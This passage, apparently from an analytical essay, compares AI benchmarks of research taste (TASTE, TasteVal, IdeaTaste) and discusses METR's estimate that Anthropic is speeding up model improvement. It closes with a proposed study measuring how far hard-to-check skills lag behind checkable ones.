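*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a skill closer to choosing problems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred.

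Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Nearly all the others did about as well as a coin toss, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's result is only just above the range expected from chance. Distinguishing a model that scores 60 percent from one that scores 65 percent would take more than 700 pairs. The test gives some evidence that models are worse than experts at this task, but it is too small to show whether they are improving.

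The human figure also depends on which pairs are counted. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, and to 77 percent when they kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the people could discuss and revise their judgements but the models couldn't. The reply accepted this but argued that varying how much reasoning each model does is fairer. Several copies of a model might still do better if they could argue about the proposals first.

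### Does the scoring explain the difference?

*TasteVal* scores experiments by their results, while *TASTE* compares a model's choices with experts' opinions. If the experts are sometimes wrong, a model with better judgement would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them. Random errors by the experts would push a good model's score down towards 50 percent.

Expert opinions can't be the whole explanation, because LMCA uses them too. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which gives LMCA the most weight, yet it did no better than chance on *TASTE*. Many of LMCA's critiques are plainly bad, and spotting a bad argument may be easier than predicting which of two reasonable research proposals an expert will prefer.

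The chance to learn from results probably matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. Each prediction is a one-off judgement, as in *TASTE*, but has a definite answer. The best models had closed about half of the gap between guessing that the score would be the same as last time and making the best prediction that the randomness of the experiments allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of the gap in October 2030. This progress looks much more gradual than the three-month doubling, which came from models that could try something, see what happened and try again.

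Another possibility is that models are better at designing research than at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the opposite. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which models wrote based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. A model that proposed a better approach than the one researchers took would also score badly on this test, so the result isn't strong evidence against Hall and Myers.

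Researchers could distinguish between these explanations using existing data. They could take pairs of *TasteVal* experiments with known results, hide the results, and ask models and experts which experiment did better. If the models predicted the results well but often disagreed with the experts, that would cast doubt on expert preferences as a test of judgement. If the models predicted the results badly and also often disagreed with the experts, they would have poor judgement when they can't learn from feedback.

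### A faster pace where answers are clear

A constant delay can start to grow if only the checkable skills speed up. Suppose legal strategy is two years behind mathematics, and mathematics then improves at double its old pace for two years while legal strategy continues at its old pace. Mathematics gains four years' worth of progress at the old pace and legal strategy gains two, so the gap grows from two years' worth to four.

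Some evidence suggests that checkable skills are improving faster than before. METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

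*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. Outsiders also can't examine most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Even an accurate estimate might overstate the gain in useful work, since maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass a coding benchmark's tests.

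The Conceptual Reasoning Index offers a hint about hard-to-check skills. It rose in a roughly straight line from late 2024 to August 2026, although METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks from October 2025. If models had also started to improve twice as fast at conceptual reasoning, one might expect the line to bend upwards. But a modest speed-up could easily not show up in the index, because it covers several companies, for which METR estimates that progress became only 1.4 times as fast, and because gains may get harder to make as scores approach the maximum.

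Todd points instead to *TasteVal*, where progress sped up at about the same time as AI research did, though only in the compute multiplier and not in the final scores. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up at Anthropic. If that help leads to better ways to train models on hard-to-check work, models may later improve faster at that work.

### How to measure the delay

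Human skill levels could provide the common scale that test scores lack. Researchers could collect 100 problems in mathematics and 100 in legal strategy that take skilled people about the same time. Students, ordinary professionals and leading experts would attempt them, along with 20 models released since 2023. Lawyers would grade the legal answers without knowing who or what had written them. For each subject, the researchers would record the release date of the first model to match each human level.

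Getting results would not take years, because many older models are still available. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, tested GPT-4 in 2026. The grading is also feasible. Twenty models and three groups of people would produce 2,300 legal answers if each group submitted one answer per problem. Grading them at 20 minutes each would take about 770 hours.

If legal strategy were two years behind mathematics at every level, that would support Todd. If the lag grew from two years at the student level to four at the leading expert level, as in the right-hand column of the invented table, that would support those who expect a lasting gap. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with other pairs of subjects, because the step from ordinary professional to leading expert may be larger in some fields than in others. They should also vary the length of the tasks, because models might stay two years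 behind on memos that take an hour but fall further and further behind on strategies that take a month to work out.
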